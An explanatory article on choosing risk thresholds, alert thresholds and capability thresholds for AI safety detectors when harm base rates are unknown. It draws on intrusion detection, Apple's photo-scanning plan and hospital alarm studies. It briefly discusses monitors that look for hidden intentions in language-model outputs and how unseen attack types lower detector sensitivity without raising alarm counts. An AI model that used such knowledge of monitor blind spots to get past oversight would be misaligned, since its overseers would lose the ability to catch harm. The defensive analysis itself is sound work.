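# Choosing numeric risk thresholds for deployed AI when the base rate of harm is unknown

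## What is a risk threshold, and why does it depend on the base rate?

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have to decide on similar limits for chatbots, coding agents and self-driving cars. They also have to choose two other numbers, the score at which an automatic detector raises an alarm and the level of AI ability at which they add stronger safeguards. All of these choices depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which the harm is present. For many of the harms that worry people most, nobody knows the base rate even to within a factor of a hundred.

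### Three kinds of threshold

An alert threshold is the score at which a detector raises an alarm or blocks a request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses detectors to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A check that needs little computing power screens all traffic using the model's internal activity, and passes anything it flags to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one uses some extra computing power but does not yet turn a user away. Over a month of live traffic, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Its predecessor had added 0.38% to the refusal rate.

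A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an AI industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A model can reach this threshold even if no one asks it for such instructions.

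The best AI example of a numeric risk threshold comes from cars. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, give an indicative figure in a footnote of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed other parts of the rules in March 2026 but kept the figure.

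*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the order in which the three thresholds connect. A company or regulator starts with the risk threshold, for instance that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The next step is a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI ability to the harm. The capability threshold is the ability at which, according to the risk model, the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. A detector is one such safeguard, and its alert threshold determines how much harm it misses.

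Koessler and colleagues (2024) still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They also criticize companies that set capability thresholds for mostly asking whether a harm is possible and neglecting how likely it is. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a graded review of nine AI companies, found that published safety frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

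### From base rate to precision

At a given alert threshold, a detector's sensitivity (also called recall, or the detection rate) is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation most wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. Neither rate measures this likelihood, which is called precision and is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

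Precision follows from simple counting. Take *N* conversations, a base rate *p*, a sensitivity *s* and a false positive rate *f*. There are *pN* harmful conversations, of which the detector flags *spN*. There are (1 − *p*)*N* harmless ones, of which it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N*. Divide the harmful flags by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which researchers also use when testing monitors for language models, for example in *PreAct-Bench* (2026). When harm is rare, precision is roughly *ps*/*f*, so a base rate a hundred times lower makes precision about a hundred times lower.

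The formula matters because researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the cases are harmful. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 judged whether outputs contained one category of hidden intention. On a set where half of them did, its precision was 0.82 and its sensitivity 0.99. Those two figures imply a false positive rate of about 22%, so precision would fall to about 19% if only 5% of the outputs contained the hidden intention.

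*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mix of Ukrainian and Russian), deals with this by also reporting precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Where the service raised no false alarms during the test, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate, so the study uses the lowest plausible sensitivity and the highest plausible false positive rate instead. This is the right approach, but even a base rate of 1% is ten thousand times higher than one in a million.

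### One detector, two base rates

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day. Its detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This false positive rate seems roughly realistic, given Anthropic's 0.05%. The company does not know whether the harm occurs in 1 in 1 million conversations or 1 in 100 million.

| Daily average | Base rate 1 in 1 million | Base rate 1 in 100 million |
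|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 1 |
| Caught | 90 | 0.9 |
| Missed | 10 | 0.1 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| All alarms | about 100,090 | about 100,001 |
| Precision | about 0.09% | about 0.0009% |

Reviewers have to open about 1,100 flagged conversations to find one harmful one at the higher base rate, and about 111,000 at the lower base rate, which is more than the system flags in a day.

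A company cannot infer the base rate from its number of alarms, because that number barely differs between the two worlds. The difference is 89 alarms a day out of 100,000, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 300 in either direction. Averaging over several months would shrink that noise, but it would reveal the difference only if the company knew its false positive rate almost exactly. If that rate rose from 0.1% to 0.1001%, the detector would produce about 100 extra alarms a day, which is more than the 89 that a hundredfold rise in actual harm would add.

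The number of missed harmful conversations does change with the base rate, and that is the number a risk threshold limits. Suppose the company tolerates at most one undetected harmful conversation a day. If 1 in 1 million conversations is harmful, it misses ten a day, which is ten times its limit. If 1 in 100 million is harmful, it misses one every ten days, well within the limit. The detector, its alert threshold and the reviewers' workload are the same in both cases.

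A second stage of screening helps a great deal, because harm is less rare among the conversations the first stage flags. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If 1 in 1 million conversations is harmful, the pair would catch 81 harmful conversations a day with about 100 false alarms, a precision of about 45%. At 1 in 100 million, the precision would still be only about 0.8%. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because both detectors will often wrongly flag the same conversation, such as a chemistry student's odd question.

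### Axelsson's argument

In 2000, Axelsson worked through this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small computer installation with a few dozen users, whose machines wrote a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

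If the installation's detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises two true alarms and one false one on an average day, so its precision is about 66%. Lowering the sensitivity to a more realistic 70% only reduces precision to about 58%. But raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

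Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and that under his assumptions it has to be below 1 in 100,000 per event. This is because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so improving it soon stops helping, while harmless events are so numerous that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are real intrusions. When he compared published test results with this requirement, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

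The required false positive rate depends on the base rate, so a company that does not know its base rate does not know how good its detector has to be. Axelsson acknowledged that he had guessed his base rate. He called the probabilities subjective and wanted future work to measure them. In the example of 100 million conversations, for just half of all alarms to be true, the detector's false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1.1 million at the higher base rate and about 1 in 111 million at the lower one.

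When harm is rare, an unflagged conversation is very likely to be harmless, mostly because of the low base rate. If 1 in 1 million conversations is harmful, only about 1 in 10 million unflagged conversations is harmful. But even if the detector never flagged anything, only 1 in 1 million unflagged conversations would be harmful.

A low-precision detector can still be useful. In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 900. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Whether to respond to a flag depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

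### Three ways of not knowing the base rate

When a harm has never occurred, as with an AI-assisted pandemic, we can't calculate its base rate by dividing past cases by the number of conversations. For catastrophic risks, the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The EU could look to accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars for its driving figure. Frontier AI lacks such historical data, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a main reason why its risk thresholds are hard to set.

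Companies have made release decisions without using a base rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The detector's sensitivity is partly a guess in these cases too, since developers can test it only on staged attempts.

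Other harms do occur, but nobody records most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic data on how common AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are, even though these harms are well documented. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that public incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 recorded incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these figures severe underestimates.

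The rise is hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI and how often each use does harm. Only the last resembles a base rate. The databases give a lower bound on total harm, and sometimes a very loose one. When the researchers searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The jump reflects 2025 entries that covered many people at once, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, rather than chatbots becoming thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times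 the bottom. The range in the running example is right at that limit.

A company's own logs are a similarly incomplete record of harm. They show which harmful conversations the detector caught and the reviewers confirmed, but the missed ones look like ordinary traffic unless somebody complains.

Finally, the base rate may change after a company has measured it well. Medical researchers call this prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, lists biased sampling and the season among the causes, and warns that a shift affects the rule that turns a score into a decision. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the effect on a system that answers only the requests it is confident about. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the old settings fell to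 0.753. Correcting for the exact new share brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. A company in this position also wouldn't know the new share, which the correction requires.

Attackers make the problem worse by changing their methods as well as their numbers. Bayes' rule lets a company apply its test results to a new base rate only if harmful and harmless cases each keep the same distribution of scores, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) explains. New kinds of attack break that condition. In tests for the US defence research agency DARPA, which Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. False alarm rates did not rise to match, so someone watching only the number of alarms would have seen little sign of the problem.

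## How do the costs of misses and false alarms fix a threshold?

A company can act on a flagged conversation or leave it alone, and it can be wrong either way. Acting on a harmless conversation can waste a reviewer's time, deny a customer an answer they needed, or at worst wrongly close an account. Ignoring a harmful one lets the harm go ahead. If the company can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and it knows the base rate, it can calculate the best alert threshold. If it doesn't know the base rate, it can still choose a threshold in at least four ways, which can differ by a factor of a thousand in the number of alarms they produce for the same detector.

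### The cost-ratio rule

Call the cost of a false alarm $C_{FP}$ and the cost of a miss $C_{FN}$, and let *p* be the probability that a particular conversation is harmful. Leaving the conversation alone costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average, and acting on it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either error.

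Medical researchers use this rule to decide when a predicted risk justifies treatment. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. If finding one cancer is worth 16 needless operations, a surgeon should operate when the probability of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. Someone more worried about missing a cancer might lower the threshold to 1%, accepting 99 needless operations per cancer found. The threshold for severe illness is rarely above 50%, because a higher one would imply that a needless operation is worse than a missed cancer.

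The ratio is a judgement. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same rule, notes that the ratio varies between clinicians and patients. It also depends on how much good the action does. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. Similarly, if a chatbot refuses an attacker who then gets the answer from another model, the refusal has prevented little harm.

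The cost of a false alarm depends on the action too, so closing an account requires a much higher probability of harm than passing a conversation to a second classifier. The rule also works only if each extra false alarm costs the same, which is no longer true once reviewers have more alarms than they can read.

Suppose, in the running example, that a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. The company should then act on any conversation with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 1 million conversations is harmful, a flagged one has a 0.09% chance, so the flags are worth acting on. At 1 in 100 million the chance is 0.0009%, and the company would do better to ignore its own detector. (The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. People could easily disagree about it by orders of magnitude when a missed user may go on to kill someone.)

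### The likelihood-ratio cut-off

The rule needs a probability, and a detector's raw score often isn't one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that a company can set the score threshold from the costs if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of cases scored 0.2 are harmful. They also assume that the base rate stays the same between training and use. That assumption usually fails for detectors of rare harms, because harm is much more common in test sets than in live traffic.

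Likelihood ratios get round this. From here on, π stands for the base rate. The odds that a conversation is harmful are π/(1 − π) before anyone sees its score, and the likelihood ratio of the score multiplies them. Put this into the cost-ratio rule, and the company should act when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio cut-off is about 100 at a base rate of 1 in 1 million and about 10,000 at 1 in 100 million. So a company that is unsure of the base rate by a factor of 100 is unsure of the right cut-off by the same factor.

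Suppose a detector gives accurate probabilities on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. A likelihood ratio of 100 then corresponds to a score of 0.990, and 10,000 to 0.9999. *Comparison of threshold tuning methods for predictive monitoring* (von Stackelberg, Goedhart and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people leave the threshold at 0.5. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which at a base rate of 1 in 1 million would be right only if a miss cost as much as a million false alarms.

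The cut-off applies to the least suspicious conversation that still triggers an alarm, which can be much less suspicious than the average flagged conversation. In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 900 on average. If the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector catches 90% of harm at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a score exactly at the alert threshold multiplies the odds by only about 52. This is below the cut-off of 100, so the company should raise its threshold a little even at the higher base rate.

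*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) argues that in fields such as financial stability, the threshold should not rise as harm gets rarer, because the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1/π and cancels the effect of the lower base rate. Rarer kinds of disaster are often worse, but the company in the running example is unsure how often one particular harm occurs, and its victims are not hurt a hundred times more if it turns out to be a hundred times rarer. Scaling the cost of a miss by 1/π would only move the uncertainty about the base rate into the cost estimate.

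### Averaging over beliefs

One response to an unknown base rate is to put probabilities on the candidates and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. At a fixed threshold with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the average cost per conversation is

$$\pi\, C_{FN}(1-s) + (1-\pi)\, C_{FP}\, f$$

This cost is linear in π, so its average over any spread of beliefs about the base rate equals the cost at the mean base rate. If the company thinks the two rates in the running example are equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 2 million and the cut-off is about 198.

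That is much nearer to 100 than to 10,000, because the higher rate accounts for 99% of the mean. Even if the company gave the higher rate only a 10% chance, the cut-off would be about 917. The table shows what different cut-offs would cost, using the earlier bell curves and one false alarm as the unit of cost.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False alarms a day | Daily cost at 1 in 1 million | Daily cost at 1 in 100 million |
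|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60,000 | 189,000 | 61,000 |
| 198 | 84% | 34,000 | 199,000 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 900 | 469,000 | 5,600 |
| No detector | 0% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

If the higher base rate is true, the averaged cut-off of 198 costs only about 5% more than the best cut-off for that rate. If the lower rate is true, it costs more than six times as much as the best cut-off for that rate, and more than using no detector.

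A fixed classifier's cost is a straight line when plotted against the base rate, while the cost of the best classifier for each base rate is a concave curve below that line (Wang and Tang, 2012, *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*). The two touch only where the true base rate equals the one the company assumed. Here the gap between them averages about 20,000 false alarms a day, so finding out which rate is true is worth at most that much to the company.

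Averaging is a problem because the mean can depend on a guess that nobody can defend. For example, if someone at the company argues for a 1% chance that the harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, including that guess alone triples the mean and lowers the cut-off from 198 to about 67.

### Minimax

A company that won't put probabilities on the base rate can choose the threshold whose worst case is least bad. The cost line above runs from $C_{FP}f$, if every conversation is harmless, to $C_{FN}(1-s)$, if every conversation is harmful. Moving the threshold lowers one end and raises the other, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

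$$C_{FN}(1-s) = C_{FP}\, f$$

Statisticians call a threshold an equalizer rule if its expected cost is the same whatever the base rate is. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) also uses the term.

The result is absurd for rare harms because, with the same bell curves and costs, the company would have to flag about 35% of harmless conversations, or 35 million a day. It would choose the same threshold if it believed a fifth of all conversations were harmful.

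The company could instead consider only base rates it finds credible. If these run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million, the worst case for any sensible threshold is the top of the range, and the cut-off is 100. The upper limit alone then determines the cut-off, so the company needs evidence for it. Something similar happens when costs are uncertain. Wang and Tang's method discards any pair of cost estimates if another pair is at least as high for both errors. A company that is unsure only about the cost of a miss therefore plans for its highest estimate.

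### Capping the false positive rate

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson offered a way to set a threshold without relying on beliefs about the base rate or planning for the worst case. The company fixes the highest false positive rate it will accept, then catches as much harm as it can within that limit. As *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out, the best test again flags every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some value, and the cap determines that value. Cases with the highest ratios add the most sensitivity per false alarm, so the company flags those first and continues until it reaches the cap.

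Capping the false positive rate is practical because ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless and so gives a good estimate of that rate. But the cap implicitly assumes a base rate. In the running example, a cap of 0.1% puts the cut-off at 52. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, that cut-off is right only at a base rate of about 1 in 520,000. A company that thinks harm is rarer than this has set its cap too high.

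*Optimizing Early Warning Classifiers to Control False Alarms* (2022) proposes a variant that maximises sensitivity subject to a minimum precision, and tests it by predicting deaths in two large hospital datasets. But a company that doesn't know its base rate can't tell from a test set whether a detector will meet that minimum precision in live use.

### Apple's photo-scanning threshold

Apple's abandoned design for finding child sexual abuse images is an unusually well-documented case of a capped error rate. Under the published plan (Apple, 2021), a user's device would fingerprint each photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare the result with fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprinting function, NeuralHash, was meant to match images even after they were resized or cropped. Apple would not be able to read any of the results until an account passed a set number of matches. A second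 fingerprint check and human reviewers would then have to confirm the matches before Apple closed the account and reported its owner.

Apple put its cap on accounts: the chance of wrongly flagging any given one had to stay below 1 in 1 trillion. In a test on 100 million innocent photos, NeuralHash had produced 3 false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of 1 in 1 million. It described this margin as two orders of magnitude, though it is really a factor of about 33. If each of the *n* photos in a library has an independent chance *q* of a false match, the probability of at least 30 false matches is

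$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{x=30}^{n} \binom{n}{x} q^x (1-q)^{n-x}$$

Apple assumed a photo library larger than any real one and arrived at a threshold of 30 matches. It didn't disclose the assumed size, but if *q* is 1 in 1 million, a threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. For a library of 100,000 photos, a threshold of 8 would have been enough.

This calculation doesn't depend on how many users have abuse images, and with such a tight cap on false flags, that number hardly matters. Among 1.5 billion accounts, Apple would expect 0.0015 wrongly flagged ones, so nearly every flag would be correct even if only a few dozen accounts in the world held enough images to trigger one. Apple could achieve this because it was counting matches, and each independent match multiplies the odds that an account holds abuse images. A company that judges single conversations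 lacks this advantage, though it could gain some of it by pooling evidence across a user's conversations. Apple's tight cap also meant more misses, since someone with 20 known images would never reach the threshold. Apple accepted this because its stated aim was to detect collections.

Critics questioned the inputs. Open Privacy's *Obfuscated Apples*, which the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis wrote before Apple published its threshold of 30, shows how much depends on *n*. Lewis guessed that the threshold was 10 and that the average user takes three or four photos a day, then worked backwards from the 1-in-1-trillion target to a false match rate of 1 in 2,858. At that rate, a new parent who takes 50 photos a day would have a 6% chance of passing the threshold within a year.

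Apple's oversized library deals with that problem. A few days later, Lewis accepted in *Revisiting First Impressions* that many of the technical objections would no longer apply if outsiders could verify the false match rate. They couldn't, because they didn't know what kind of photos Apple had tested or how many fingerprints the database held. In one reassuring outside check, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two accidental matches in about 2 trillion comparisons between public images, roughly in line with Apple's figure.

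Even so, the assumed error rate was less certain than its margin suggests. The margin easily covers chance variation in the main test, but Apple had tested only about 500,000 ordinary sexual images, an obvious place to look for false matches. It found none, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 in 1 million for such images, six times the supposed worst case.

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) found that accidental matches were far more common among photos of faces than among other photos, and Apple reproduced the results. The paper acknowledges that the match threshold and human review would remove many of these errors. But the binomial formula also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold for a family's photos because they tend to show the same few faces. If the false match rate for one library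 of 100,000 photos were 1 in 10,000, its chance of reaching 30 matches would rise from practically zero to about 1 in 4 million.

Apple abandoned its scanning plan for reasons other than error rates. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers objected mainly that only policy decisions would stop such a system from searching for other material that governments dislike. EFF, a digital rights group, delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). It later explained that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and risk bulk surveillance, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Those costs would fall on everyone whose photos were scanned,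 whether or not the system flagged them. They are part of neither $C_{FP}$ nor $C_{FN}$, and no match threshold could have reduced them.

### Decision curves

A company can also leave the base rate open and show how the decision changes with it. Decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006, does this for the cost ratio. Its starting point, as *Decision curve analysis* explains, is the threshold probability $p_t$, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. The method uses it to weigh false alarms against correct detections:

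$$\text{net benefit} = s\,\pi - f\,(1-\pi)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds $p_t$ and compares it with the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero.

A medical study can often take the base rate, π, from its own data, but a company that doesn't know its base rate has to vary π as well. The table shows the net benefit of the detector in the running example, measured as the number of harmful conversations caught per day after a deduction for false alarms.

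| Cost of one miss | Base rate 1 in 1 million | Base rate 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | −10 | −99 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 80 | −9 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 89 | −0.1 |
| 1,000,000 false alarms | 90 | 0.8 |

If one miss is less bad than about 1,100 false alarms, the company should switch this detector off at either base rate. If one miss is worse than about 111,000 false alarms, it should keep the detector on at either. The unknown base rate affects the decision only between these two figures, so a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may be enough to decide.

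A range of cost ratios may also not be enough to choose a threshold from the table. According to the step-by-step guide, a predicted risk of 40% is no use for making a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. Whoever draws up the table can also pick a range that makes the detector look good. Flores and colleagues condense such a range into one number by averaging the avoidable cost over a stated interval of cost ratios, which leaves out the ratios that no clinician would find plausible.

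### Why AUROC says little about rare harms

Most tests of detectors report much less than this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Accuracy is nearly worthless for rare harms, because a detector that never flags anything is almost always right.

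AUROC is a better measure, but it has a subtler flaw. It is the area under the curve of a detector's sensitivity plotted against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) weights all false positive rates equally, from 0 to 100%. A company with 100 million conversations a day can use only very low false positive rates, and the range below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC. One detector might rank 98% of harmful cases above every harmless case and score the other 2% at random. Another might rank 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case, and every harmful case above the remaining harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but at a false positive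 rate of 0.1%, the first catches 98% of harmful cases and the second catches none.

A detector can also have a near-perfect AUROC but very low precision. With the earlier bell curves, the detector in the running example has an AUROC of 0.999, yet more than 99.9% of its alarms are false even at the higher base rate. Nikolopoulos makes the same criticism of AUROC for very rare events, where it is close to 1 and no longer separates models that perform very differently on the most extreme scores.

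Flores and colleagues, building on work by the statistician David Hand, also object to how AUROC handles costs. For a calibrated model, AUROC amounts to an average over many cost ratios, weighted according to the model's own scores. The relative importance of a miss and a false alarm therefore depends on the model, when the people who bear the costs should decide it. They still consider AUROC useful when the number of cases that can be acted on is limited but not yet known, as with intensive-care beds.

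For rare harms, a developer should report sensitivity at false positive rates a company could tolerate, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and plot the curve on logarithmic axes so that these low rates are visible. The developer should also report the size of the harmless test set, because even a large set may contain few false alarms. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million harmless conversations produce only about ten, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 54,000.

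## How many false alarms can people handle?

The calculations so far assume that somebody acts on every alarm. But people have limited time, and they learn from experience how often alarms are false. If a company lowers its alert threshold too far, its staff catch less harm even though its detector flags more. AI companies have published little about how well their reviewers perform, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, control rooms and laboratory experiments.

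### Alarms in intensive care

People who receive many false alarms may respond to alarms more slowly or weakly, which is called alarm fatigue. In a case that made the news in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. The US agency that investigated concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

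Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe that case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* and report how many alarms such staff face. For 31 days they recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive-care units in San Francisco, which had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. There were about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day. Four nurse-researchers compared 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false.

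One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most recording channels, accounted for 45% of the checked alarms. This makes the 88.8% slightly less typical than it looks. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

Many of the true alarms didn't require treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, normally warrants drugs only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded 334 true alarms from one patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168 true alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding those 334, the monitors raised about 3,500 alarms for this rhythm, true and false, so a nurse who responded to one had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of finding a patient in a life-threatening episode of that length.

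Better settings would have removed many of these alarms with little downside. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit or silenced a second alarm for the patient's long-standing irregular rhythm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. In the cardiac unit, 91% of the alarms for a possible lack of blood to the heart lasted no more than a minute, too short to meet the usual definition of the problem. A one-minute delay would have prevented most of them.

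### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, supplies hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version on 27,697 patients in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision). In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues cited these results as a reason to test the model in other settings.

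The second version is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same sensitivity.

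The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 in one of the four systems and 37 in another, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases. Precision also depended on the base rate. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its precision there was only 20%. In Oregon, where the AUROC was 0.85, precision was 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common.

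These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a nurse can get many alerts about the same patient. When every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. An AI company also has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users, and the figure that matters for its reviewers is the precision per item in their queue.

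Hospitals can silence repeat alerts about the same patient for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but precision would stay low.

### Do people stop responding?

None of these hospital studies measured whether staff ignored alarms. The classic experiments on that question are in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

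Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Under the cost-ratio rule, a person should check every alarm of a given kind if that kind's precision is above the threshold, and none otherwise. Someone who checks a quarter of the alarms spends time on many false ones and still misses most of the real events.

Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). They estimated that people do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability had a stronger effect on performance when people were busy.

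The 70% figure does not apply directly to precision, because reliability in such experiments usually means accuracy, which is a poor guide when events are rare. At MetroHealth, the second sepsis model was right about 95% of the time, yet four out of five patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed than the experiments suggest. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Although 45% of the alerts were false, the study found no sign that centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft for themselves.

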